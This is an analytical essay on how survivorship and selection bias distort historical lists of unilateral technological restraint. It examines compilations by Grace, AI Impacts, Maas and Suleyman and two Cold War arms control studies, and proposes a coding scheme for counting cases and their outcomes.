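# Survivorship bias in the historical record of unilateral restraint

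## What unilateral restraint is, and how its record can mislead

Unilateral restraint occurs when a state or firm that could pursue a technology chooses not to, without a binding agreement, while at least one rival remains free to pursue it. Examples from the history of weapons and industry now figure in the debate over artificial intelligence, where people disagree about whether one country or company can safely stop while others continue. Doubters point to arms races, and their opponents point to weapons that nobody built and research programmes that governments closed. The strength of this evidence depends on how the cases came to be remembered, because people can cite only episodes that left a record.

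Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, surveys delayed and abandoned technologies in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). He uses "restraint" broadly, for a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing, or at least deploying, a technology, and several of his examples are not unilateral restraint. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era, so states gave them up as part of a bargain. England went without mechanised sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Investors who stay out for fear of the law are acting under coercion, even if no such law exists, as is a state that stops under threat of sanctions or attack. Weavers worked for some five thousand years before the flying shuttle arrived in 1733, but people cannot choose to forgo a machine they have not thought of. Ability is the hard part of the definition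 to verify, because a government that tried and failed to build something has every reason to describe the failure as a choice.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a recent paper on AI, uses "restraint" in a different sense, to mean a strategy in which the United States would convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if it had AI powerful enough to do so. The paper distinguishes this from declining to develop the technology at all, which is the sense that matters here. It is still relevant to the difference between states and firms, because it cites research on Chinese military writers who treated the capabilities of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as an extension of American state power. A company that holds back may be thinking only of another company, while a foreign government judges the decision as if Washington had made it.

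The unit of counting is the episode, which is one actor's decision about one technology over a stated period. Two firms that each decline the same product therefore count as two episodes. The value forgone is what the actor expected to gain from the technology at the time of the decision. The main rival may then match the restraint by holding back as well, carry on as it would have done anyway, or exploit the restraint by using it to gain at the restrainer's expense. A rival that builds what it always meant to build has not exploited anyone, though the restrainer may still regret the decision.

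### Survivorship bias and its neighbours

Survivorship bias is the error of studying only the cases that passed some filter, such as success or fame, as if they were all the cases. The standard illustration concerns American bombers in the Second World War. The statistician Abraham Wald worked through an example in memoranda he wrote around 1943, reprinted as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980). In his example, 400 planes set out and 380 came back. Of the planes that returned, 320 had no hits and the other 60 had 102 hits between them. Someone who inspected only the returning planes would find 102 hits, none of which had brought a plane down. Wald assumed that enemy fire caused all 20 losses and that every hit was equally dangerous, then calculated the chance of surviving a hit that would fit these totals. It was 0.851, so about one hit in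 seven was fatal.

Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found no advice in Wald's highly technical memoranda to put armour where the returning planes showed no holes, though the popular story has him telling the air force to do so. But a colleague, W. Allen Wallis, later wrote that the military tended to favour protecting the parts that showed the most hits, and that Wald assumed planes hit in the more vulnerable parts were less likely to return. For historians, the most important detail missing from the popular story is that Wald knew 400 planes had set out, whereas nobody knows how many times unilateral restraint has been tried.

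Researchers can produce a similar distortion themselves when they choose cases by outcome. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) examines the claim that repressing labour helps an economy grow. Scholars had reached that conclusion by studying Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which had all grown rapidly under governments that kept tight control of labour. Geddes scored a much larger set of developing countries on a four-point scale of labour repression and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. The claimed relationship disappeared in this larger set, where repression accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in growth and was associated with slightly slower growth.

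The slow-growing countries had been in the World Bank's tables all along. A writer who collects only examples of successful restraint can likewise correct the error by looking up the failures, but survivorship bias is harder to correct because the failures may have left no record. A list of historical cases can suffer from both errors at once, and a reader who sees only the finished list can't tell them apart.

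Censoring is a separate problem, in which an episode is in the record but its final outcome is unknown because it was still running at the time of the count. In an essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas puts the length of the Tokugawa shogunate's ban on firearms in Japan at 250 years. By that figure, a historian counting in the ban's two-hundredth year would have been tempted to record it as permanent restraint, when it should have been recorded as ongoing. Geddes describes a related error, in which a researcher ends a case history at a particular date because of how things stood on that date.

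### Four filters

Every episode has some recording probability, the chance that it appears in the lists or archives that people consult. For it to appear there, someone must at least write it down, and someone else must later pick up that account. Lustick (1996), in *History, Historiography, and Political Science*, complained that social scientists build their cases from historians' narratives with virtually no attention to how they choose among them, although accounts of a period often differ in substance and in the theories behind them. The lists of restraint that Katja Grace, Maas and others have compiled depend on both steps. Four filters seem likely to affect which episodes get recorded, and they do not all bias the record in the same direction.

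Successes attract more writing than failures, and the best evidence for this comes from the study of firms. Jerker Denrell, a professor of organisational behaviour at Stanford, observed that people call a decision visionary when it turns out well and reckless when it turns out badly, even where the behaviour was essentially the same (Krakovsky, 2004). Denrell's paper, *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, adds that books and the business press strongly favour successful organisations. The same bias would plausibly affect the record of unilateral restraint. A leader who gives up a weapon and sees the rival follow is remembered as a statesman and attracts biographers. If the rival presses on, the same decision is more likely to appear in a chapter on military unpreparedness, where people seeking examples of restraint are unlikely to look.

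Actors often decline things they barely wanted, and these refusals are easy to cite as examples because nothing went wrong afterwards. Cases where restraint meant giving up a lot are scarce. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of arguments about whether AI could multiply economic growth, points out that there is little record of regulating technologies able to raise output tenfold, since few if any have existed. So even a scrupulous historian's list would consist mostly of cases with smaller stakes. Maas concedes in Verfassungsblog that the features that seem to have helped past unilateral restraint include a long development time with an uncertain benefit and no profitable uses along the way. An actor in that position gives up rather little by stopping early.

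Actors whose restraint is exploited lose standing or disappear. As Krakovsky relates from Denrell's research, companies that follow a failing strategy either go out of business or change course, and in both cases information about the strategy becomes scarce. A firm that declined to pursue a product and then went under is no longer there to explain the decision. A state that held back, fell behind and then rushed to catch up may be remembered as a latecomer, with its years of restraint forgotten. Less information is probably lost about states, because they rarely vanish and most of them keep archives, but embarrassed governments can keep those archives closed. Denrell's research also concerns businesses, not states.

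The remaining filter makes restraint look rarer than it was. Technologies that nobody built leave few records, while people remember new weapons and the failures of arms control. Maas argues in Verfassungsblog that people therefore underestimate how often restraint has happened, and he warns that his own survey may undercount it. Some decisions left no clear documents, and some technologies are so absent today that no one suspects they were ever seriously considered. In other cases the documents exist, but later readers assume that the engineers simply found the idea unworkable, so they don't count abandoning it as a choice.

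That last assumption will sometimes be correct. Maas acknowledges that in some of his cases, people apparently stopped because they believed the technology would not work or would cost too much. An unbuilt machine is therefore only possible evidence of restraint, and a historian still has to show that somebody could have built it and wanted to. Nobody knows how many hidden episodes there are, and the cases that came to light cannot be used as evidence that there are many.

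### How often actors hold back, and how often rivals match them

Debates about restraint tend to confuse two rates. The rate of holding back is the share who refrain among actors able and tempted to pursue a technology. The rate of matching is the share of restraint episodes in which the main rival also held back. "Nobody ever gives up a useful technology" is a claim about holding back, while "if we stop, they won't" is a claim about matching, so evidence against one is not evidence against the other.

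Suppose fifty actors are able and tempted to act. If five of them refrain, and the main rival also refrains in four of those cases, the rate of restraint is 10 percent and the rate of matching is 80 percent. Restraint is rare but usually matched. Now suppose twenty refrain and only two are matched by their rival. The rate of restraint has risen to 40 percent and the rate of matching has fallen to 10 percent. An optimist could cite the 80 percent matching rate in the first case and the 40 percent restraint rate in the second, but neither figure alone would help a government decide what to do. Matching also doesn't show that one side's restraint caused the other's, since a rival may hold back for its own reasons.

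The rate of holding back and the rate of matching have different denominators, which causes a good deal of confusion. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, notes that discussions of such bias at times get stuck on disagreement over the appropriate frame of comparison. The rate of holding back is measured against everyone who was tempted, including those who went ahead, while the rate of matching is measured only against those who held back. A list of restraint cases, however long, leaves out everyone who went ahead, so the rate of holding back can't be calculated without a second list that covers them.

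The filters affect the two rates differently.

| Filter | Effect on the apparent rate of holding back | Effect on the apparent rate of matching |
|---|---|---|
| Success is celebrated | Little direct effect | Raises it, because matched restraint is the kind that people praise |
| Cheap restraint is easy to cite | Raises it, by adding actors who felt no real temptation | Raises it where the rival also had little to gain |
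| Exploited restrainers drop out | Lowers it somewhat, since these actors did hold back | Raises it, because unmatched episodes go missing |
| Unbuilt technologies leave few records | Lowers it | Lowers it, because a technology that nobody built is one that every rival passed up |

When one side holds back and the other builds, historians can see from the rival's machine that a choice existed. When both sides hold back, as in the bottom row, there is no machine, so the most complete successes of restraint are the most likely to go unnoticed. The opposite happens when success makes an episode famous. Which tendency is stronger may well vary from one technology to the next.

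### The size of the distortion

A short formula shows how much these filters can matter. Count an episode as a success if the main rival also held back, and as a failure otherwise. The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. If successes and failures enter the record with different probabilities, then on average:

apparent odds of success = true odds of success × (recording probability of successes ÷ recording probability of failures)

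Suppose that 30 of 100 episodes of restraint succeeded and 70 failed. The true success rate is 30 percent, and the odds of success are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Suppose also that successes have a 0.8 probability of being recorded and failures only 0.2, because successes become famous and losers disappear. The record will then hold 24 successes and 14 failures. A historian who reads every entry correctly will still report a success rate of 24 in 38, or 63 percent. The odds have risen from 0.43 to 1.71, a factor of 4, because successes were four times as likely to be recorded as failures.

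The probabilities could also be reversed, for example if most successes were technologies that nobody built or wrote about. Then only 6 successes and 56 failures would reach the record, and the same historian would report a success rate of 10 percent. The underlying history is the same in both cases, but a government would take the first record as a reason to try restraint and the second as a reason not to.

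Only the ratio between the recording probabilities of successes and failures matters. If both were 0.2, the record would hold 6 successes and 14 failures, giving the correct success rate of 30 percent, even though most cases would be missing. A large record can still mislead if the two probabilities differ, and finding more cases in the same archives does not help if they are skewed in the same proportions.

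Readers of history need to use the formula in reverse, to estimate the true success rate from the recorded one. If the recorded rate is 63 percent and a reader believes that successes were four times as likely to be recorded as failures, the reader should infer a true rate of 30 percent. If failures were four times as likely to be recorded, the true rate is 87 percent. When several filters act independently, their ratios multiply, so a fourfold bias towards success and a fourfold bias against it would cancel exactly, and the recorded rate would match the true one only by luck.

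The relation is standard in statistics. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) gives it in logarithmic form, as a correction for samples that deliberately over-represent rare events. The correction works there because researchers who study war can count the whole population. King and Zeng's data set of pairs of countries since the Second World War has 303,814 observations, of which 1,042 were at war. The correction requires the true share of events in the population, and for restraint that share is what is in dispute.

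King and Zeng also warn against a subtler mistake, using the example of a study that takes its liver-cancer patients from a local hospital and its healthy subjects from the general population. The patients differ from the healthy subjects in having cancer, but also in having sought out a doctor and taken the right tests, and a careless analyst will confuse these differences. Similarly, if historians hear of successful restraint mainly from large democracies with open archives, and of failures from everywhere, large democracies will look unusually good at restraint whether or not they are.

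## How the best-known lists of restraint were put together

The lists of past restraint that people cite in arguments about AI are short and recent, and most of their compilers explained how they chose their cases. The compiler's choice is therefore the easiest filter to inspect, because readers can work out which cases the stated rules would exclude, whereas they can't recover decisions that left no papers.

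### Grace and AI Impacts

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argued against the belief, which she often encountered among people who feared advanced AI, that technology follows a fixed path and that trying to slow any part of it would be futile and extreme. She listed ten kinds of technology that she guessed had substantial economic value, and whose research or uptake appeared drastically slower than it could be because of concerns about safety or ethics. They included nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning, geoengineering (deliberate interference with the climate) and new recreational drugs. She added that many others could probably be included, but that she had no time to review them.

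The entries are guesses, and Grace noted her doubts alongside them. She listed nuclear, biological and perhaps chemical weapons, but wondered in the same line whether they just weren't useful. She also said she might have misread the European data rules that had slowed one of her surveys. In the most concrete entry, she says the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

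The list is nearly enough for Grace's purpose, because one sound counterexample refutes the claim that valuable technologies always get built, and she offered ten candidates. But she had no reason to list technologies that people worried about and built anyway, so the list can't show how often worry stops a technology. It also gives few actors or dates. In the strep A example, the vaccine makers were obeying the law, so if anyone practised unilateral restraint, it was the United States. A historian would still have to find out whether other countries were free to run the trials and did. The entry closest to unilateral restraint is the genetic modification of humans. Grace observed that countries barely pursue it, without any explicit agreement, although it would make them more competitive. A scientist in China went to prison after editing the genes of babies.

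AI Impacts, the research group that Grace co-founded, then tried to compile cases more carefully in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project studies when concerns about harm to others can outweigh large, concrete incentives to pursue a technology. A case qualifies if an actor might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but passed it up because of downsides that wouldn't directly affect that actor. To find cases, the researchers brainstormed, asked other people and searched related writing. They then chose a promising example and worked through a standard set of questions, in a guide that AI Impacts described as forthcoming.

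AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, last edited in October 2023, has seventeen entries. The group had investigated three of them: geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to see whether a vaccine works. Each of these includes an estimate of the value given up. The other fourteen, from airships to the use of nuclear explosions in construction, are labeled "plausible", with a note that nobody had investigated them.

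Requiring substantial value was an improvement because it counters the tendency to collect refusals that gave up little. Choosing promising examples was less helpful, because if the researchers began with the cases that looked strongest, finding that those three held up gives little reason to trust the other fourteen.

In its nuclear power entry, AI Impacts treats three decisions by different actors as one case with alternative starting dates: 1964, when a Californian utility cancelled its planned reactor at Bodega Bay; 1987, when Italians voted in a referendum; and 2011, when Germany decided to close its plants. The American decision concerned a single site, and the United States built most of its reactors later. All three investigated cases are dated "to Present", so their final outcomes are unknown.

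Nine of Grace's ten entries reappear in some form in the AI Impacts collection, and the exception is a catch-all for research in fields that scientists find embarrassing. Because the two lists have nearly the same contents and come from one small group, they count as one list and don't confirm each other.

### Maas's wider net

Maas wanted to persuade legal scholars concerned with the long-term future that restraint deserved study, and his survey in Verfassungsblog includes almost anything that people delayed, dropped or never built. American drivers turned away from electric cars in the early twentieth century, he writes, because petrol cars seemed more masculine and suited to touring. Early work on neural networks may have lost decades because funding and hardware had already gone to a competing approach, symbolic AI. Bureaucratic infighting held up India's nuclear weapons programme. It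 would be a stretch to call any of these delays a decision to give up something the actor wanted.

His deliberate cases are better examples of restraint. The physicist Edward Teller's planned ten-gigaton bomb, with 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons, known at the time as "death dust". Other projects on the list ended only after a long trial. The United States abandoned Project West Ford after putting half a billion copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about a decade on a programme to build "machines that think" before cancelling it.

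Maas gives most of these entries a phrase or a line, and he calls them candidates and describes his essay as a work in progress. In the nuclear weapons entry, he reports that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 programmes they had undertaken or considered. The rest of his survey and the lists from Grace and AI Impacts don't include the number of actors who faced the choice.

The three compilers also disagree about motive, which determines which cases qualify. Maas thinks that only a few of his cases reflected genuine concern about risks, treaties, international standing or public opinion. If he is right, the rule that Grace and AI Impacts use, which requires concern about safety, ethics or harm to others, would exclude most of his survey. Excalibur, an American plan for a missile defence laser powered by a nuclear explosion, appears in Verfassungsblog among the systems that the United States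 gave up over risks and treaty commitments. AI Impacts files it separately from the cases of concern for others, under miscellaneous failures to pursue one's own interest, and adds that nobody has looked into it. Somebody has to read the Excalibur papers before the case can support either view.

Maas's list doesn't support his conclusion that the record of restraint, though imperfect, is better than one would expect from rational self-interest. That conclusion is about a rate, so he would also need the cases in which states went ahead. He would also need some estimate of what each actor stood to gain by going ahead, because a self-interested actor would drop a useless project anyway.

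### Protest movements, and technologies that spread anyway

A researcher who had taken part in several protests against AI compiled another list to find out whether such protests could work. The researcher chose technologies that had commercial or geopolitical forces behind them comparable to those behind AI, critics with motives similar to those of AI's critics, and a protest movement that might have made a difference. The six cases are geoengineering experiments, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, genetically modified crops, and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Five of them also appear in the AI Impacts collection.

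The compiler spent between two and five hours researching most cases, disclosed this, and asked experts to point out mistakes. Each case still has a numerical range for the influence of protest, meaning the probability of the outcome with protests minus its probability without them. After so little research, these ranges can only be informed guesses. They are 30 to 50 percentage points for Europe's halt on approving genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, and 1 to 15 for Sweden's decision to give up its nuclear weapons programme.

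Selection is the larger problem. In all six cases somebody stopped or restricted something, so the list includes no protest movement that faced equally strong interests and failed. Geddes found the same fault in research on labour repression and growth. The compiler did exclude some favourable examples. The US Senate cut funding for the Boeing 2707, a supersonic airliner, in 1971 after campaigns by more than thirty groups, but the compiler left it out because the aircraft also had serious technical problems and rising costs. The compilers of the broader lists could have applied the same test.

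Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, in effect drew up the opposite list in his book *The Coming Wave* (2023). He looked at general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the printing press, which spread through a whole economy and lead to further inventions. He concluded from their history that technologies spread by default and that AI will too. But a technology has to spread to count as general-purpose. If enough countries had refused electricity for good, it would never have qualified, and Suleyman would have had no reason to discuss it. Choosing cases this way guarantees his conclusion, much as choosing only abandoned technologies would guarantee the opposite one.

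He does consider societies that resisted. By his account, the Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727, Japan's shoguns shut out the world for almost 300 years, and imperial China refused British manufactures. He counts all of these as failures because each society eventually adopted the technologies. Maas, however, counts the shoguns' 250-year ban on firearms as restraint. Which of them is right depends on how long a delay is needed. A ban a tenth as long would be more than enough for someone who wants to give engineers ten years to make a technology safer, but even the full 250 years would not satisfy someone who thinks the technology must never exist.

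Suleyman's claim is also about technologies, whereas the rate of restraint is the share of actors who hold back. A technology needs only a few willing builders to exist. If twenty governments consider a weapon and seventeen decline to build it, the weapon still exists and may spread later. He could be right that almost every powerful technology arrives eventually, even if most of the actors who could have built it at a given moment chose not to.

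| List | Purpose | What admits a case | Depth of checking | What the rule excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | To rebut the idea that technology is inevitable | Guessed economic value; progress slowed by worries about safety or ethics | Guesses, with doubts flagged | Restraint for reasons of cost or strategy; technologies built despite the worries |
| AI Impacts | To learn when concern for others beats incentives | Substantial value passed up because of harm to others | Three cases investigated, fourteen not | Restraint out of self-interest, except in a short side list |
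| Maas, in Verfassungsblog | To show that restraint deserves study | Almost any documented delay, abandonment or failure to build | Mostly a line per case | Undocumented decisions; projects that went ahead |
| Protest cases | To learn whether protests against AI could work | Strong drivers, comparable motives, a protest movement | Two to five hours for most cases | Protests that achieved nothing; restraint without protest |
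| Suleyman | To argue that powerful technologies spread | The technology became general-purpose | A book's worth of history, with resistance treated as an exception | Any technology that people successfully contained |

None of the five compilers systematically recorded what the main rival did. The AI Impacts list has columns for the key actors, the value, the period and the explanation. A column for the rival's response would have been easy to add but awkward to fill in, since it is hard to say who the rival is when a hospital ethics board blocks a vaccine trial. Without that information, the lists can't show how often rivals matched the restraint, however many cases the compilers add.

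### Two studies of the Cold War

Arms policy researchers do examine what rivals did, and two recent studies of American and Soviet behaviour reach conclusions that look incompatible. In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, written for UNIDIR, the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, Bidgood and Revill (2026) examine whether one state acting alone could get arms control moving again as treaties collapse. They define a unilateral initiative as a measure by one state, or a group of states, to reduce or eliminate weapons without necessarily demanding anything in return. They chose three: President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear tests in 1985, and the first President Bush's nuclear initiatives of 1991, which withdrew most short-range nuclear weapons from the field.

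Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne wrote *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (2021) for the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia. Critics were warning that new American nuclear weapons would start another arms race, and the three analysts thought history showed otherwise. They tested the idea that American building provokes rivals to build, and its corollary, which they call "inaction-inaction", that American restraint leads rivals to hold back. They report "virtually no empirical evidence" for the corollary. They drew on declassified documents and interviews with more than a dozen former senior officials from both parties.

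Both studies examine each case in far more depth than the lists do. Bidgood and Revill draw on memoranda, diaries and records of telephone calls, and describe the measure, the response, the circumstances and the effects for every initiative. They also warn that three American and Soviet cases limit how far anyone can generalise, and offer their findings as hypotheses. Trachtenberg and his co-authors make a much broader main claim without any such warning.

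That claim rests on eight turning points in American nuclear policy since the 1960s. Six were moves towards new weapons, new defences or new plans for using them:

- the adoption of "limited nuclear options" in 1974
- the "countervailing strategy" of 1980
- the nuclear rebuilding programme of the 1980s
- the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme
- the withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the deployment of missile defences in the early 2000s
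- the recent return to nuclear modernisation

Only two of the turning points were decisions to hold back: forgoing missile defence in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and relying less on nuclear weapons after the Cold War. Turning points of this kind are sensible cases for testing whether American building provoked the Soviet Union, but they include only two cases for testing what American restraint achieved.

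Trachtenberg and his co-authors also argue that Soviet programmes continued after Washington cut back the Strategic Defense Initiative. They quote Richard Perle, a Pentagon official under Reagan, on the decision by Robert McNamara, defence secretary in the 1960s, to stop at 1,000 silos for Minuteman missiles. Perle thought this gave Soviet planners a fixed number of targets to design their forces against. Bidgood and Revill's three cases were all public announcements by national leaders, so they don't include ceilings set in ordinary defence planning, like McNamara's.

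The choice of cases therefore explains a good deal of the disagreement. Nixon's decision falls outside a study of nuclear policy because it concerned biological weapons, and the 1985 moratorium falls outside a study of turning points in Washington because it was Moscow's. The second exclusion is unfortunate. The United States declined to match the moratorium, so the episode might have helped Trachtenberg and his co-authors argue that restraint goes unmatched in general, though it would have given less support to the argument that Moscow was the problem.

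Even where the studies discuss similar events, they use different standards of success. Trachtenberg and colleagues judge the decision to forgo missile defence by what happened to Soviet offensive weapons, and cite an estimate that Soviet strategic warheads rose from about 2,000 in 1972 to about 12,000 by 1990. Both sides did accept limits on missile defence itself in the treaty of 1972. Because the case ended in a binding agreement, it is a poor test of unilateral restraint. It also leaves open whether "matching" should mean giving up the same weapon or slowing the arms race as a whole. Supporters of the treaty had promised that it would do both, so the warhead figures do count against that promise.

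Bidgood and Revill err in the other direction. They credit the 1985 moratorium with reviving talks on nuclear testing and laying the groundwork for later agreements, although the Reagan administration kept testing throughout. In an annex to their study, Dmitry Stefanovich argues similarly that Russia's recent moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles, which has since ended, somewhat slowed the arms race in Europe. It may have, but it is hard to think of an initiative that would count as a failure by such a generous standard. Their study mentions an earlier Soviet test moratorium, which Nikita Khrushchev began in 1958 and abruptly broke three years later, only as a reason for American officials to distrust the next one.

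### The case both studies share

The 1991 initiatives are the only case both studies cover, so the choice of cases can't explain why they disagree about it. Trachtenberg and colleagues list the American withdrawals with other post-Cold War restraint, then write that others did not reciprocate. Their evidence on the initiatives is a 2020 report in which the State Department judged that Russia was not adhering to all of its commitments under them and no longer felt bound by its pledge to eliminate nuclear warheads for its ground forces.

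Russia had such commitments to break only because Moscow had responded to Bush. On 5 October 1991, eight days after Bush's announcement, Gorbachev announced a long list of Soviet cuts. The episode was closer to mutual restraint that later partly broke down, but the passage leaves out Gorbachev's response, so a reader who knew only this account would think the United States had disarmed alone.

The same passage lists the end of American nuclear testing in 1992 as restraint that others failed to copy, noting that France, China, India and Pakistan all tested afterwards. But Gorbachev's reply to Bush had included a one-year halt to Soviet tests, and Bidgood and Revill cite the physicist Frank von Hippel, who holds that this halt prompted Congress to legislate for an American one. If von Hippel is right, the United States was itself following Soviet restraint. The State Department report adds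 that Russia has since carried out experiments with some nuclear yield.

Bidgood and Revill acknowledge that Moscow did not take up every measure Bush proposed, and that the cuts to short-range weapons never became legally binding. But in discussing the impact of the initiatives, they don't mention the State Department's finding that Russia went back on part of what it had promised. Anyone recording the case should give a cutoff date, because it counts as a match if the record stops at the end of 1991 but as a partial lapse if it stops in 2020.

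This case shows that the phrase "virtually no empirical evidence" is too strong, since a rival did answer American restraint with restraint of its own. One case can't show that rivals usually do this, and Bidgood and Revill don't claim that they do. They suggest the timing was unusually good, because both countries had largely finished modernising their strategic weapons and their leaders already trusted each other.

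Trachtenberg and colleagues make a better argument with their evidence about Soviet motives. They quote Harold Brown, defence secretary under President Carter, who told Congress in 1979, "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." They also cite a 1995 study for the Pentagon, which concluded that the number of weapons the Soviet Union built depended mainly on the needs of its defence industry. If so, for much of the Cold War the Soviet Union carried on as it would have without American restraint. In Perle's story about the Minuteman silos, by contrast, the Soviet Union exploited an opening that American restraint had created. The two kinds of evidence appear side by side as though they supported the same conclusion, but a government deciding whether to hold back would want to know which response to expect. It gives up the value of the weapon in either case, but loses more if a rival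 exploits its restraint.

### Whether the bias runs the other way

Maas argues in Verfassungsblog that people remember broken arms control, while technologies that were never built are little remembered. If that is right, lists like these understate how common restraint was.

The broken agreements are the weaker part of this argument. A state that cheats on a treaty is breaking a bargain, which shows little about how often states hold back without one. If people remember these failures disproportionately, this mainly distorts their beliefs about negotiated restraint.

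Suppose the record contains 50 actors who were able and tempted to build something, and 10 of them held back, a rate of 20 percent. If another 15 held back and left no trace, the true rate is 25 out of 65, or 38 percent, and Maas is right that the record misleads. This possibility matters for any argument from remembered cases that states never pass up a useful weapon, although the figure of 15 is invented and nobody knows the real number.

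We can infer very little from the same hidden cases about whether rivals follow. Suppose the main rival also held back in 4 of the 10 recorded episodes, a matching rate of 40 percent. The true rate would be 16 percent (4 of 25) if rivals matched none of the 15 hidden episodes, and 76 percent (19 of 25) if they matched all of them. Maas's argument is compatible with any rate in that range.

Forgotten restraint was sometimes unilateral. When nobody anywhere built a technology, it is reasonable to guess that the restraint was mutual, but his survey also contains projects that one side dropped and the other pursued. All three powers that he names gave up radiological weapons. By contrast, when a Soviet committee rejected OGAS, a plan for a national computer network, the United States was building the network that grew into the internet. Few people remember OGAS, so a rival's success does not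 always preserve the memory of a project that the other side dropped.

Even when nobody built a technology, that is weak evidence that a rival matched another country's restraint, because the rival may never have wanted the technology. The United States never built Teller's ten-gigaton bomb. A historian would have to look in Soviet archives to find out whether the Soviet Union turned down a similar weapon or never wanted one, since the footnote about Teller doesn't cover this.

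## Deciding what counts as a case and how it ended

The two Cold War studies disagree about the 1991 nuclear initiatives partly because neither defined in advance what would count as a rival holding back, or how long to watch for it. Researchers who count wars or strikes deal with this problem by writing a coding scheme, a set of rules for which events to count and what to record about each one. They should write it before they read the cases, so that they can't change the rules to suit a case they like. A workable scheme for restraint needs three entry conditions and four outcome codes.

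### Which decisions enter the count

A decision counts as a case if the actor could have proceeded with the technology, had a reason to, and faced a rival that was active in the same field and free to continue. Evidence of ability should be something such as a prototype, a field test, or a programme with staff and a budget, rather than the actor's word.

A reason to proceed is harder to establish, because a technology can be worth a great deal to a country but very little to whoever decides. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three cases the group investigated, and puts the possible benefit of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, for a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. But it leaves open who could have captured the value in these cases, and so whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. For instance,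 earlier covid vaccines would have saved many lives, but Pfizer and Moderna might have earned little extra from them. AI Impacts calls this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation. A coder should therefore record who made the decision and what they expected to get from it.

The coder should also name one main rival and record what that rival was doing on the date of the decision. If the coder can't name one, the case doesn't count as unilateral restraint. The episode ends on the day a binding agreement takes effect, because from then on the actor is keeping a bargain.

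The count should also include decisions to go ahead, because the rate of restraint can't be calculated without them. The easiest to identify are those where somebody seriously proposed restraint and the actor refused. A proposal can reasonably be counted as serious if a person or body with access to the decision-maker made it before the decision, in a document or at a meeting that left minutes. A weapon that was eventually built, such as the American hydrogen bomb, can therefore still supply a case if someone with that access argued for restraint while the question was open.

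*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes an argument of this kind in Moscow. In the late 1960s, a faction in the Soviet defence ministry thought the country's biological weapons programme was ineffective, and unnecessary while Soviet nuclear strength was growing. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the programme, had to win them over, and the Soviet Union went on to expand it. The period therefore contains two episodes. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union considered giving them up but decided against it. The Soviet refusal is included when calculating how often states hold back, but not when calculating how often rivals match restraint.

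Appeals from a rival are a borderline case. When Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in 1985 and asked Washington to do the same, President Reagan told his officials to look for other steps on testing that the United States might propose. Bidgood and Revill find that officials in his administration held different views on whether and how to engage with Moscow on arms control, but they don't name anyone who urged Reagan to accept a halt. Under the definition above, the American refusal would count as a case only if archival records showed that someone did.

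Actors who went ahead without debate were also tempted, so in principle they belong in the denominator. But there is no proposal for a coder to read or date, so finding these actors is a sampling problem that requires a complete list of everyone who was able to proceed. Meanwhile, a coder can flag the refusals so that readers can calculate the rate with or without them.

### Four outcomes

People often ask whether a case of restraint "worked", but a single answer mixes up at least four things.

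| Code | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Held | Did the actor keep to what it had said it would forgo? | Yes, until a stated date; broken, with the date; still running |
| Matched | Did the main rival hold back from the same technology over the same period? | Yes; partly; no; unknown. Record what the rival declared separately from what it did |
| Exploited | Did the rival change course because of the restraint, and gain at the restrainer's expense? | Yes; no; unknown |
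| Delayed worldwide | Did the most advanced programme anywhere reach the capability later than it otherwise would have? | Yes; no; unknown |

The 1985 moratorium shows why the codes have to be separate. Gorbachev first promised to stop testing from 6 August until 1 January 1986, or longer if the United States also refrained. Bidgood and Revill record that he renewed the halt several times and kept it up for 19 months, until an American test in February 1987. The restraint held for much longer than he had first promised, but the United States didn't match it and carried out more than 20 tests in the meantime.

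The United States probably did not exploit the Soviet testing moratorium. American nuclear modernisation had been under way since 1981, and Reagan concluded in December 1985 that the country would have to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. The United States therefore seems to have carried on as it would have anyway. There is also little reason to think the moratorium delayed nuclear weapons technology worldwide, since the most advanced American work never paused.

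The moratorium may not even belong in the count. Reagan told reporters that the Soviet Union had finished its tests and had no more to do, and some American officials believed that it had carried out an unusually large number just before the halt. If they were right, the Soviet Union had little reason to test in the autumn of 1985, and the decision fails an entry condition. This objection is weaker for the later renewals, because a country with a nuclear arsenal will usually find something to test after a year and a half. A careful coder might treat each renewal as a new decision, but one well-known episode would then count several times in any total.

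### The American renunciation of biological weapons

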